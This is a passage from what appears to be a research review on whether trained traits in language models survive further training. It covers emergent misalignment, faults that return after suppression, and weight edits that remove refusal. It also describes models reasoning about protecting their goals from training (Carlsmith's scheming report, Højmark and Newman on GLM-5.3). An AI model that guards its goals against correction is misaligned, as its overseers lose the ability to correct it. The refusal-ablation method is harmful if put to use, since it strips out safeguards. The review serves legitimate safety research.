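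f = (1 + n) / (2 + n_H + n).

Bringing this to one half takes n_H sandbox exposures, so doubling the earlier training doubles the number needed. A learner that instead moves a tenth of the way towards each new outcome reaches one half after at most seven sandbox exposures, however long its earlier training lasted.

Even for the learner that counts, occasional failures begin long before the habit reverses. Increasing n_H from 10 to 1,000 raises the number of sandbox exposures needed for reversal from 10 to 1,000. But if an evaluator checks one decision per exposure, the number of exposures after which a violation has probably occurred rises only from 4 to 37. A company that cares about the average refusal rate and one that cannot tolerate a single failure would therefore disagree about how durable the same trait is.

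The results also depended on what the networks learned from their rewards. Some learned to repeat their own rewarded actions instead of predicting the reward. With full replay, these networks always followed the rule in the sandbox, but without it they switched completely to the task within 10 exposures. These simulations support the idea that continued pressure preserves the behaviour it rewards. They do not test whether it leaves by-products unprotected, because Brennan and colleagues did not track a separate by-product.

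A law firm that downloads a model usually can't replay the original training data, but it can penalize changes from the downloaded model's predictions without knowing why the model has any of its traits. Yanagisawa and colleagues tested such a penalty on a small Qwen model. They trained it on maths solutions written in French and asked it questions in English. With ordinary fine-tuning, an average of 74.6% of its answers during training were in French. With the penalty, the average stayed at 5.5%, the same as before training. That 5.5% includes some errors by the language detector.

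With the penalty, the model still learned maths from the French solutions. Its accuracy rose from 29.3% to 51.8%, compared with 59.1% without the penalty. The penalty worked best when applied early, at full strength for the first of three passes through the data and then fading to zero. Applying it only during the last pass left 39.1% of answers in French. The experiment tested only one small model and one habit, but it suggests that a developer can protect a trait without replaying the training that produced it.

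### Traits that affect their own training

In reinforcement learning, a model trains on answers it has written, so its traits help to determine its training data. This can protect a trait even from an objective that opposes it. Suppose a model refuses dangerous requests with probability p, and a new rule gives helpful answers a reward of 1 and refusals 0. If we treat the log-odds of refusing as a single adjustable weight, one update changes it on average by

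−ηp(1 − p).

If a developer instead supplies helpful answers and trains the model to predict them, the change is −ηp. At p = 0.999, this weakens the refusal habit 1,000 times as fast as the reward does. The reward opposes refusal just as clearly, but the model hardly ever writes a helpful answer for it to reinforce. In eight attempts at a prompt, the chance of getting at least one is about 0.8%. With GRPO, the model learns nothing from a group of eight refusals, because they all score the same. Refusal's protection from the reward depends on how often the model refuses, so it would apply equally whether earlier training selected for the trait or produced it as a by-product.

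A model might also influence its training on purpose. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026), of the safety lab Apollo Research, report that this language model occasionally reasons about how training might reinforce its actions. In some cases, it considered that a misaligned action now could make similar actions more likely later, and took this into account when deciding what to do. The researchers had not tried to elicit this reasoning, and the tests did not mention training. The model seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted, but Højmark and Newman warn that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. Their examples come from evaluations of a finished model, so they don't show that this reasoning has ever protected a goal from training.

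In his report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses whether a model could protect its goals by pursuing reward during training. According to what he calls the crystallization hypothesis, those goals would stay unchanged. The model's behaviour would already earn as much reward as its abilities allow, so further training would improve only its abilities.

Carlsmith doubts that goals and abilities are so easy to separate. He imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks for a million years in exchange for billions of dollars to give away. A machine adjusts the altruist's brain throughout to reinforce good stacking. Trying hard to stack well might not preserve the altruism, because the person could come to love bricks for their own sake. Carlsmith allows for a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which goals change somewhat but stay close enough to the originals for the strategy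 to be worthwhile.

He credits Katja Grace with another objection. Suppose a model behaves well in training so that it can later make as many paperclips as possible. A model that wanted to make staples would have the same reason to behave well and would earn the same reward. Training would then support the good behaviour without favouring either goal, so whether the model wanted paperclips or staples could drift, as θ₂ does when the old loss controls only θ₁.

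## Models that behave alike but were trained differently

Like the paperclip and staple models, models A and B behave alike despite their differences. If models that behave alike always kept their behaviour equally well under further training, a developer could measure a model's refusals today and ignore the training that produced them. To test this, researchers train models in different ways, check that they now behave alike, and then give them all the same further training.

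### What outputs leave open

As with the product network S = uv, two networks can give the same output but respond differently to the same small update. *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs* (Ger and Barak, 2026) extends this kind of analysis to small recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back in as they process a signal. In the simplest case, ten numbers calculated from the weights determine how the network learns. Four of them determine its output, and therefore its loss. The other six don't affect the output, but they change how far a gradient step moves it.

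Ger and Barak built two networks that agreed on the four numbers and differed in the six. Their outputs stayed identical even when the input was noisy. But when both networks trained on the same task, one stalled for a while at a plateau that the other never reached.

Those six numbers do not always reflect a network's past. Ger and Barak trained a network on one task, then on another, then on the original task again. Under plain gradient descent, all ten numbers returned to the values they had before training on the second task, because training conserves certain combinations of the weights, much as it conserves u² − v² in the product network. Adding noise to the training targets broke this conservation, and the six hidden numbers drifted while the output barely changed. Nonlinear networks retain such traces of past training more readily. So a difference in training history may or may not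 leave a trace that matters later, and we cannot tell which from equal outputs.

Language models can behave alike despite large differences of this kind. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained one model on equal amounts of English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's output probabilities on texts in both languages, until the two agreed almost perfectly. They also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to match the same outputs.

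When all three models were trained on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster than the other two, which learned at about the same rate as each other. In an arithmetic version, a model that had once known multiplication and division also relearned them quickly. If we treat being bad at Korean as a disposition, all three models had it to the same degree, but it was least durable in the model that had once known Korean. Copying the behaviour into fresh weights removed this difference in durability.

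Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, tested whether a long period of shared training removes the differences left by earlier training. The study used pairs of small image classifiers with identical initial weights. One network in each pair learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, while the other learned them in the opposite order. Both then trained on the same images of all ten digits, in the same sequence. Within 10,000 updates, both networks in 16 of the 20 pairs had reached at least 97% accuracy, with no more than 0.2 percentage points between them.

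The matched networks still disagreed on about 3% of test images, and their internal activity differed by 0.139 on a scale where 0 means no difference. In five pairs that continued for 50,000 updates, the internal difference ended at 0.190. In the one test that bears on this, the internal difference had little effect on what the networks could learn next. Mutlu froze the networks after 10,000 shared updates and trained a new output layer on each. The networks that had started with the low digits did 0.58 points better with 50 labelled examples per digit, but only 0.09 points better with 500.

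Other traces of the past fade quickly. Hofmann and Mäder reset the least active units in some of their networks every 400 updates. Right after a reset, a short trial on new tasks clearly distinguished these networks from the rest, but trials 100 and 200 updates after a reset did not. (A smaller difference appeared after 300 updates, which they could not explain.)

### Twins with the same rewards

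In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, Schulz (2026) asked whether a model learns new tasks faster if its earlier rewards depended on its own answers. The design comes from a 1967 experiment on pairs of dogs. One dog in each pair could end a series of electric shocks by pressing a panel, while its "yoked" partner received the same shocks whatever it did. Most of the yoked dogs later failed to learn to escape shocks by jumping over a barrier. The dogs with control learned this as well as dogs that had never been shocked.

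Two copies of a language model start out identical, so comparing them avoids the bias that individual differences can introduce when comparing two dogs. In Experiment 1, copies of Qwen3-0.6B played a text game in which they chose A or B twice. The model had already learned to answer "B, then A". Each copy then trained for 64 updates, with eight games per update. The "contingent" copy received a reward 90% of the time after "B, then A" and 10% of the time after any other answer. The "yoked" copy received the same rewards in the same order, regardless of what it answered.

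Both copies received a small penalty for choosing B first, to represent the effort of pressing the panel. Each update also included practice on a second game, where the correct answer was "A, then B".

Schulz then made sure that this history could affect the next task only through the weights. Each copy began that task with an empty prompt and a fresh optimizer. Schulz also rescaled the hidden units in every copy to a common standard, so that differences in scale could not affect learning speed.

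The new task was a version of the game with the letters X and Y. The copies learned each of the four possible answers in separate runs of 32 updates. Schulz calculated each copy's expected reward minus its expected cost at six points during training, averaged the six scores, and subtracted the score from before training. By this measure, the contingent copies gained an average of 4.02 points more than their twins, and the contingent copy gained more in all eight pairs.

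This advantage did not show in their answers beforehand. When the target was the same letter twice, the contingent copies began 2.36 points behind their twins for one letter and 0.88 points behind for the other. After four updates, they were ahead by 9.66 and 12.21 points. By 16 updates, all the copies were close to the maximum score, so the twins differed in how fast they learned but not in their final scores.

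In a replication with eight separately trained starting models, the advantage was positive for all eight and averaged 3.02 points. It averaged 3.90 points across four starting models for the larger Qwen3-1.7B.

Training with yoked rewards did little harm. The yoked copies gained 0.56 points more than reference copies that had practised only the second game and had no rewards to learn from, a difference that could easily be zero. Contingent rewards helped, as the copies that received them gained 3.81 points more than the reference copies.

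But the twins had also practised different answers. Across the original eight pairs, the contingent copies answered "B, then A" in 4,039 of 4,096 games, and the yoked copies did so in 634. To see how much this mattered, Schulz trained more copies to imitate the contingent copies' answers without the game-by-game rewards. These copies gained 3.35 points more than the reference copies, nearly as much as the contingent copies did, so most of the benefit could have come from practising one answer consistently.

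### The same answers as well as the same rewards

Experiment 2 removed this difference in practice. Both copies in a pair trained on the same prewritten answers in the same order, and each received two rewards per update. Two of the eight games in each update had the answer "B, then A". The contingent copy received its rewards for those two games, and the other copy received its rewards for two games chosen without regard to the answers.

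The next task had a new format and required three answers in a row, each chosen from three options. This time the copies learned from the correct answers instead of rewards. Over the first eight updates, the contingent copies gained 8.67 points more than their twins, and the difference was positive in all 16 pairs.

Some of that difference may come from where the copies started. The contingent copies' probability of giving the correct sequence was already 2.92 points higher before the new training began. Schulz subtracted this initial gap, but a higher starting probability can also make the probability rise faster. If two copies start at 4% and 7%, for example, and training adds 2 to the log-odds of both, they rise to about 24% and 36%. The second gains about 9 points more from the same change in log-odds.

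Those starting values are invented, but Schulz acknowledges that Experiment 2 cannot separate the two effects. The experiment shows that the link between answers and rewards changed the weights in a way that affected later performance. It is weaker evidence that two copies with the same initial performance on the new task would learn it at different speeds.

### Swapping the Jacobians

In Experiment 1, Schulz could separate the effect of the starting answers from the effect of the training steps by building a linear approximation of each copy from its starting answers and its Jacobian (the gradients of its outputs). With the Jacobian held fixed, Schulz could simulate the 32 updates without training the real copy, and combine one twin's starting answers with the other's Jacobian.

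In a simplified example with invented numbers, the target's log-odds start at −0.4 in the contingent copy and −0.2 in the yoked copy. When each copy is updated using its own Jacobian, each update adds 0.3 to the contingent copy's log-odds and 0.2 to the yoked copy's.

| Jacobians in the simulation | Contingent copy after four updates | Yoked copy after four updates | Contingent copy's extra gain |
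|---|---|---|---|
| Each copy has its own | 0.8 | 0.6 | +0.4 |
| Both have the yoked copy's | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| The copies exchange them | 0.4 | 1.0 | −0.4 |

Swapping the Jacobians between the two copies would leave the advantage with the contingent copy if it came from the starting answers, and would move it to the other copy if it came from how each training step changes the answers.

Using stand-ins with each copy's own Jacobian, Schulz predicted that the contingent copies would gain 3.08 to 5.39 points more than their twins, depending on the target. Schulz saved these predictions before training the copies on the new task, and the real differences ranged from 3.27 to 5.39 points. When the stand-ins for both twins used the Jacobian of the model the twins started from, the predicted advantage almost disappeared, ranging from −1.44 to 0.38 points. Exchanging the twins' Jacobians reversed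 the predicted advantage.

The Jacobian depends on the current weights, so this result fits the argument that the past adds no predictive information once the present state is known. The earlier rewards affected later learning by changing the weights. Someone with both sets of weights could have predicted which twin would learn faster without knowing which one had received contingent rewards. However, the exchange happened only in the simulation, and the stand-in does not explain how contingent rewards produced a different Jacobian.

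Schulz measured how quickly the copies learned something new, not how long an old trait survived. A model that learns quickly might also lose its old traits quickly, or its training steps might be larger only in directions that those traits do not depend on.

The target that reversed the rewarded answer came closest to testing whether an old habit could be overturned. In the first eight pairs, the contingent copies had an advantage of at least 3.27 points on every target, including this one. In the replication, their advantage on the reversed target was only 0.61 points, with an uncertainty range that included zero. All the copies had also practised the reversed order of answers in the second game, so they already gave it often. The experiment therefore doesn't establish whether contingent rewards make a habit easier or harder to remove.

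### When the model first sees the data

Feng and colleagues directly measured how well training on music data survived later training on chemistry. They varied the share of the music dataset that models saw during pretraining from none to all, then post-trained the models on the music data and afterwards on chemistry. Models that had seen a larger share in pretraining forgot less of the music data, with lower loss on it after the chemistry training.

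The models that saw music data early also saw more of it in total, because some of it appeared in both stages. Feng and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison in which every model saw the music dataset once, divided in different proportions between pretraining and post-training. Models that saw more of the data in pretraining had a higher loss on music immediately after post-training but a lower loss after the chemistry training. A developer who chose the model with the lowest music loss at the end of post-training would have chosen one that retained less.

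To explain this, they analyse a two-layer linear network in which the strength of each feature is a product of weights, S = uv. Music and chemistry share some features but require them at different strengths, so training on one subject moves those strengths away from what the other requires. Other, specialised features are useful only for music, and the chemistry data never activate them.

If both weights behind a feature are zero, their gradients are also zero, so training cannot strengthen the feature. Pretraining on general web text leaves the specialised features at zero, so post-training can improve the model on music only by altering the shared features, which the later chemistry training changes back. Adding some music data to pretraining makes the weights behind the specialised features nonzero. Post-training can then strengthen those features, and the chemistry training produces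 no gradient that would weaken them.

The theory gives a plausible mechanism, but the protection follows from its assumption that chemistry never activates the specialised features. Taken literally, the theory also implies that a model without early exposure could never fully match the others on music, because it would lack features the task uses. But the real models reached nearly equal losses. Their weights start at small random values instead of exactly zero, so a late start probably slows the growth of these features without preventing it.

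Early exposure also helped models with a billion parameters when the instruction dataset was Tülu 3, improving the trade-off between retaining the instruction training and learning the next task. It did not noticeably improve that trade-off with FLAN, an older instruction dataset.

Feng and colleagues then looked for a similar pattern in OLMo-2-7B, a public model whose pretraining they could not change. They used the pretrained model's loss on each of 50,000 Tülu 3 examples to estimate how familiar the example already was, and fine-tuned the instruction-trained version on chemistry. Among examples on which the instruction-trained version had similar losses before the chemistry fine-tuning, it forgot the familiar ones about a quarter as much as the unfamiliar ones. Familiar examples may differ in other ways, such as containing more common phrases, so this is weaker evidence about timing than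 the experiments that controlled timing.

### Good conduct after harmless training

The best evidence about an alignment trait comes from *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, which compares two versions of Qwen3-32B. Developers had fine-tuned both on answers that Anthropic's model Claude wrote from a philosophical perspective centred on impermanence. Before that, one version had also gone through Model-Spec Midtraining, which used synthetic documents. The test measured how often the models committed murder or exfiltration, the unauthorised copying of data, in simulated scenarios.

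Both versions were then trained on ordinary prompts with answers written by Qwen itself. Their conduct got worse, although nothing in this training rewarded murder or exfiltration. At its worst point, the version without midtraining had lost 88% of its improvement over the original model, compared with 39% for the midtrained version.

That looks like a large difference in durability, but each version was run only once, and the two did not start equal. In a separate evaluation, the rate of bad conduct was 12.3% without midtraining and 4.3% with it. The original model's rate was between 40% and 46%.

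These figures allow a rough check on the log-odds scale. If the original rate was 43%, losing 88% of the improvement would take the first version from 12.3% to about 39%, a rise of 1.5 in log-odds. The same rise would take the midtrained version from 4.3% to about 17%, a loss of only a third of its improvement. The difference in starting rates alone could therefore produce a gap like the one between 88% and 39%. This calculation is not conclusive, because the starting rates come from a different evaluation session. A fairer test would repeat the training several times and match the two versions on their initial behavior.

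### Repeating the same solutions

Developers sometimes teach a model to reason by showing it a small set of worked solutions many times. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, tested whether this makes the reasoning more fragile. All the training used mathematics solutions that the base model, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, had written itself, so the material taught it nothing new.

Sheikh trained a "drilled" model on 579 solutions, repeating each about eight times, and a "once-trained" model on 4,480 different solutions, using each once, in the same number of updates. A third, "fresh-solution" model was trained on the drilled model's problems just as often, but with a different correct solution each time. This separates the effect of repeating texts from the effect of having few problems.

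All three models then went through further training that did not teach mathematics. One version was a single pass through ordinary instructions. Two shorter stress tests tripled the learning rate. One used the same kind of instructions, and the other used puzzles with answers but no reasoning. The table shows the percentage of held-out mathematics problems that each model solved.

| Model | Before later training | After one pass of instructions | After instructions at the higher rate | After bare answers at the higher rate |
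|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drilled | 95.4 | 86.0 | 59.3 | 22.5 |
| Once-trained | 94.6 | 94.8 | 94.7 | 94.8 |
| Fresh-solution | 94.6 | 95.0 | 94.9 | 94.2 |

The fresh-solution model was trained on as few problems as the drilled one, but the later stages did not harm it, so repeating the texts caused the damage. The base model had solved 94.7% of the problems before any of this training, and it held up well in the same later stages. Drilling had made a skill the model already had easier to disrupt. The later stages began with a fresh optimizer, so the fragility must have been in the weights.

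Under the stress test with instructions, the drilled model lost 12.6 to 61.1 points more than the once-trained model, depending on the training run and the set of drilled problems. In a gentler stage of instruction training, filling 6.25% of each batch with the model's original training texts almost eliminated the extra loss. All the experiments used LoRA, so the result may not carry over to full fine-tuning.

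The drilled model had lost very little of the skill, as measured by the training needed to restore it. After the stress test with instructions, five updates on new reasoning examples closed 98% of the gap between the drilled and once-trained models.

Repetition had a different effect on a skill that the base model lacked. Sheikh trained models to multiply five-digit numbers in base 7 within a limited number of tokens. The drilled model reached 37.9% accuracy, compared with 66.3% for the once-trained model. In the gentler later stage, the drilled model lost no more percentage points than the once-trained model, but somewhat more as a share of what it had learned. All three models lost the skill entirely in the stress test.

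### How much behaviour has to match

Sheikh matched the models on accuracy, but their token probabilities differed even before the later training. The drilled model gave the base model's own solutions about 10% less probability per token. Most of this gap came from places where both models ranked the same next token first but the drilled model gave it a higher probability. A developer who measured these probabilities could have identified the drilled models.

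That measurement still did not predict whether the stress tests would harm a model. Sheikh trained another model on solutions that favored the base model's most likely choices, without repeating any text. Its probabilities moved three-quarters as far from the base model's as the drilled model's had, yet neither stress test harmed it. Harm might begin at a threshold between those two distances, but repetition seems to have done more than make the drilled model more certain.

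Better measurements of a model's behaviour can narrow the range of ways it might respond to further training. But even knowing every output would not always be enough to predict the response, because Ger and Barak's networks had identical outputs and learned differently. Hofmann and Mäder confirmed this in their own networks by rescaling some hidden units without changing any output. The stronger the rescaling, the more it changed how the networks responded to a new task.

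Training history can help predict how well a model's dispositions survive further training, even when the model's behaviour at the checkpoint, B₀, is known. That is, P(r_N | B₀, X, H) can differ from P(r_N | B₀, X). The two would be equal if B₀ were replaced with the full training state, S₀. For example, models A and B could refuse the same requests today but keep different shares of their refusals after the same training on contract summaries.

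These experiments don't show which of the two chatbots would keep more. They vary timing, repetition and whether rewards follow answers, but not whether a trait was selected or hitchhiked, spreading because it was tied to something else that earned reward. In Feng and colleagues' models, knowledge of music lowered the loss directly whether it came early or late. Sheikh's drilled and once-trained models both trained directly on correct solutions. Schulz came closest, since training rewarded "B, then A" in one twin and gave the other no incentive to answer that way. But that compares selection with no selection, because the answer didn't hitchhike in either twin.

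## Comparing directly trained, by-product and edited-in traits

The closest evidence about directly trained and by-product traits comes mostly from models with deliberately planted faults. Researchers trained some faults directly, produced others as side effects of training on something else, and changed behaviour by editing the weights without training. They then trained the models further to see which changes remained.

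### A fault nobody trained for

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues published the first report of emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned a chatbot on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws, and it began praising dictators and recommending crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. Most of this misbehaviour disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, as Nadaf recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026).

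This training selects for writing insecure code, and the broad misbehaviour looks like a clear by-product. The loss depends only on how well the model predicts the code, so a harmful answer to "I feel bored" cannot affect it.

These kinds of trait are harder to tell apart inside the network. Nadaf recorded the activity of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as it processed the same reply after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and again after one describing the speaker as cautious. The difference between the two recordings pointed in similar directions for four unrelated subjects. When Nadaf removed these directions from the model's activity throughout a harmful fine-tuning, the rate of broad misbehaviour was zero, compared with 27.7% without the removal. Removing the same number of random directions had no effect.

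But removing the reckless directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow fault. Training may therefore have strengthened a general pattern of reckless speech because that pattern helped produce the narrow fault. If so, training selected for the pattern but not for its effects on other subjects.

Emergent misalignment is also far from universal. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) compared 12 open models trained on insecure code with copies trained on secure code. Only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became clearly more misaligned than their copies in both runs.

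### Is the broad fault more stable?

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) asked why models learn the broad fault when they could learn only the narrow one. They fine-tuned models on harmful advice in one field and penalised changes in the models' output probabilities on other subjects, measured by KL divergence. With this penalty, the models could learn to give bad advice in that field and behave normally elsewhere, so a narrow solution exists, although ordinary fine-tuning tends not to find it.

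They compared the two solutions on efficiency and stability. An efficient solution fits the bad advice well with a small change to the model. For example, if moving the weights a distance of 1 towards the broad solution lowers the loss as much as moving them 2 towards the narrow one, the broad solution is twice as efficient. A stable solution keeps its low loss under random perturbations. The broad solution did better on both measures.

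The broad solution, in which the model is generally malicious and also gives bad medical advice, is more stable than the narrow one, in which it only gives the bad advice. This suggests that the selected trait, bad advice, is more likely to survive later training when the by-product, general malice, accompanies it. If selected traits generally outlasted by-products, we might instead expect later training to remove the malice first and leave the bad advice.

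This is still indirect evidence about durability. The loss measures the bad advice in both solutions, so its stability does not show how long the malice would last. Random disturbances also differ from further training, which pushes the weights in particular directions. A stronger test would put both solutions through the same unrelated fine-tuning and track the two traits separately.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, raising and lowering the learning rate in different patterns to look for a less harmful solution. No run produced a model that behaved much better on other subjects with an equal or lower training loss. This fits the claim that the broad solution, in which the model also misbehaves on other subjects, is easier to reach. But the search covered one model and one dataset, and nothing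 in the training discouraged this wider misbehaviour.

Nadaf's curvature measurements could support either view of durability. The weights of three misaligned models had changed in overlapping directions, and the original model's loss curved about seven times as much along these directions as along matched random ones. That could help explain why a small change in the weights is enough to reach the broad solution, but a small change back might then be enough to undo the misalignment.

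One experiment seemed to show that the broad misbehaviour is very easy to undo. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again. Just 40 safe examples removed most of the broad misbehaviour, and the model continued to behave well through the second round of risky advice.

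But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the second round of risky advice made the model misbehave again. The difference in length had made it look as if training on the safe answers removed the by-product quickly and permanently. Their main test used eight general questions, so it could not show whether the risky financial advice faded faster or slower than the broad misbehaviour.

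### Suppressed faults that return

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, studied a directly trained fault and a by-product in the same base model, GPT-OSS-20B. They trained one copy on 2,000 multiple-choice questions. Most of the questions included a cue pointing to a wrong answer, such as a claim that an MIT researcher had chosen it, and the training answers followed the cue. They trained a second copy on insecure code, and it became broadly misaligned as a by-product.

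The cues made the first copy switch to the wrong answer on 70.3% of the questions it could otherwise answer correctly. The second copy misbehaved in 29.5% of its answers to eight open-ended questions.

He and colleagues then suppressed both faults. They used 1,000 questions with misleading cues and correct answers to suppress cue-following. The broad fault had no particular trigger to target, so they used 500 general safety examples for it. Finally, they retrained the suppressed models, either on more of the data that had caused the fault or on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples.

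The table shows the rate of each fault for two methods of suppression. In imitation, the model trains on good answers. PEARL, a reinforcement learning method from He and colleagues, cuts saved bad answers off partway and rewards the model for recovering.

| Fault | Suppression | After suppression | After 2,000 examples of the original kind | After 6,000 unrelated examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue-following | Imitation | 5.9% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
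| Cue-following | PEARL | 2.0% | 21.8% | 4.1% |
| Broad misbehaviour | Imitation | 3.8% | 7.2% | 0.9% |
| Broad misbehaviour | PEARL | 1.0% | Under 2% | 0.1% |

After imitation training had suppressed both faults, training on 2,000 examples of the original kind restored 46% of the lost cue-following but only 13% of the lost broad misbehaviour. In log-odds, the rises were 2.2 and 0.7. A fault that returns quickly may have persisted without showing in the model's behaviour, so cue-following, the directly trained fault, could be the more durable of the two.

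The same figures also support the opposite conclusion if we ask how durable the good behaviour is. One model had trained directly on resisting the cues, while the other had learned to behave well from more general examples, and the directly trained resistance faded faster.

The retraining also differed, since more questions with cues directly trained one model to follow cues again, while more insecure code did not directly train the other to give harmful answers to everyday questions. The faults differed in how many situations triggered them, and the suppression data differed in kind and amount. Any of these differences could explain the result, even if the faults' origins had no effect.

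After training on the unrelated data, which rewarded neither fault, cue-following rose from 5.9% to 11.1% and broad misbehaviour fell. The rise could be a drift back towards the model's original behaviour, because GPT-OSS-20B followed the cues 26.1% of the time before anyone planted a fault. Researchers would need to train the original model on the same 6,000 examples to find out.

The measured size of the by-product trait's return also depends on which judge model is used. When scored by the main judge, training on 18,000 examples of insecure code raised broad misbehaviour by 11 percentage points in the model where imitation had suppressed it. With three other judges, the rise was about 1, 5 and 13 points.

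With PEARL, the rate stayed under 2% through the same 18,000 examples. The fault had the same origin under both methods, so its origin cannot explain why it returned under the other method but hardly at all under PEARL.

### Good conduct with and without direct training

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) tests whether directly rewarding good traits makes them last. The researchers rewarded a model for 15 traits, including honesty, fairness and openness to correction. Conversations designed to bring out these traits made up 5% of its reinforcement learning data.

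A control run used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness. That model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas the model rewarded for the traits improved on seven. The comparison resembles the test that removes a trait's effect on reward, and suggests that the gains came from rewarding good conduct.

Jagadeesh and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to give bad medical advice. Its scores fell by an average of 0.26 on two health evaluations and 0.10 on three broader alignment evaluations. A comparison model's scores fell by 0.33 and 0.36, so the difference between the two models' declines was much larger outside medicine.

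However, the comparison model had not yet gone through this reinforcement learning. In most of their other experiments, Jagadeesh and colleagues used a baseline with the same amount of ordinary reinforcement learning, but not in this test. They acknowledge that a large amount of reinforcement learning might make good conduct more durable even without special rewards for good traits.

A higher starting score could also account for part of the difference. On one of the broader evaluations, the comparison model lost 46 points and the rewarded model lost 7. If they had started at 94% and 98% (hypothetical scores), the comparison model would have fallen to 48%, a drop of 2.8 in log-odds. The same drop would have taken the rewarded model to about 74%, a loss of 24 points. In this example, the higher starting score explains some of the gap but not all of it.

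The project also produced two models that could support a better comparison of directly trained and by-product traits. The first received rewards for good conduct only in health conversations, yet it did better than the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. The second received rewards for good conduct in every field except health and science, and it improved on health evaluations. Good conduct on health questions was therefore a direct target in the first model and arguably a by-product in the second, whose added data excluded health. Researchers could match the two models on their health scores and give them the same further training, but the harmful fine-tuning test did not include either model.

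### A preference the data never mention

The model chains in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* also contain both directly trained and by-product traits. The first model in each chain trained on 90 examples that gave the owl as the answer to questions such as what its favourite animal was. Each later model trained only on number sequences that its predecessor wrote, so its preference for owls was a by-product of learning to continue the sequences.

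Every generation trained on numbers started as a fresh copy of the original model, so the fall from 0.556 to 0.211 over those generations shows how well each model passed the preference on, not how long one set of weights keeps it. The researchers chose two of the three chains because the first models in those chains produced many usable sequences, so the rates may not be typical.

Comparing models within the chains is more informative about origin. All the models had trained with a standard system prompt, a short instruction that precedes every conversation. When the researchers removed it, the directly trained models still named owls in 75 to 87% of their answers, while the tenth-generation models never named them.

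The tenth-generation models named owls in none of their answers, but the preference for owls was still present in their internal activity. The researchers measured how a tenth-generation model's activity differed from the original model's, then added this difference to the original model's activity. The original model then named owls in about 19% of its answers without the system prompt.

The directly trained preference appeared in a wider range of situations, but this could be because it was much stronger. The directly trained models named owls in every answer when the system prompt was present. To compare durability, researchers would need a directly trained model that names owls in about 56% of answers, and would then give it and a first-generation by-product model the same unrelated training.

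### Behaviour changed by editing the weights

Editing makes it possible to study a behaviour that no training ever favoured. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, edited five chatbots so that they stopped refusing harmful requests. They first found a direction d by subtracting the models' average internal activity on harmless prompts from their average activity on harmful ones. They then changed the matrices W that write to the model's main stream of activity:

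W′ = W − d dᵀW.

The edited matrix's output never has a component along d. If d is the first of two axes and the old matrix would output (3, 4), the edited one outputs (0, 4).

Glass and colleagues removed the direction completely in the three Llama models. In Qwen3-14B and SOLAR-10.7B, they searched for the edit strength in each layer that best suppressed refusals with little effect on harmless prompts. They therefore selected these edits for their effect, and only the Llama edits involved no selection.

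The edits lowered the average refusal rate from 90% to 6%. Fine-tuning on general instructions raised it to 61%, even though only about 0.1% of the examples were refusals. By Glass and colleagues' measure, the edits lost 69% of their effect on average. After reinforcement learning from human feedback, the refusal rate was only 7%, and the edits had lost 2% of their effect. The two kinds of training used different data and settings, so these results do not show that reinforcement learning generally preserves edits better.

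The Llama edits kept 38% to 56% of their effect through the instruction training. The Qwen edit kept 15%, and the SOLAR edit seemed to keep none. In this small group, selecting an edit for its effect did not make it last longer, but the models may differ in many other ways.

SOLAR also shows why a comparison model matters. The edit cut its refusal rate from 60% to 4%, and instruction training then raised it to 62%. The same training raised the unedited model's rate from 60% to 79%, so the gap between the edited and unedited models shrank from 56 points to 17. By this measure, the edit kept about 30% of its effect, although it would look completely reversed without the comparison.

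Further training never reversed more than 0.79% of an edit in the weights, even when most of the refusals returned, so the models must have recovered by other means. Whether the edits seem durable therefore depends on whether one checks the weights or the refusals after instruction training, since only the weights suggest that they are.

The results show that a change in behaviour can survive some kinds of further training even if training never selected for it. They do not show that edited traits last as long as trained ones, because Glass and colleagues did not compare their models with others that had learned the same behaviour through training. The return of refusals could even be evidence that trained traits are durable, since earlier training had probably rewarded refusal and the edit had only blocked it.

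### What else differs

In all of these comparisons, traits with different origins also differ in strength, breadth, amount of training data, age, or several of these.

A trait's initial strength affects both how far it can fall and how much its rate changes for a given change in log-odds. The faults in He and colleagues' study began at 70.3% and 29.5%. In Yanagisawa and colleagues' study of neutral fine-tuning, starting probability alone predicted much of the later fluctuation. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that behaved better at the start deteriorated more when trained on insecure code, but those models also had further to fall.

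Breadth is the range of situations in which a trait appears. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that even broad misbehaviour is uneven across prompts. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how far each test prompt was from the harmful training data. The farther a prompt was from that data, the less harmful the trained model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Two traits could therefore have the same average rate on one set of prompts and very different rates on another.

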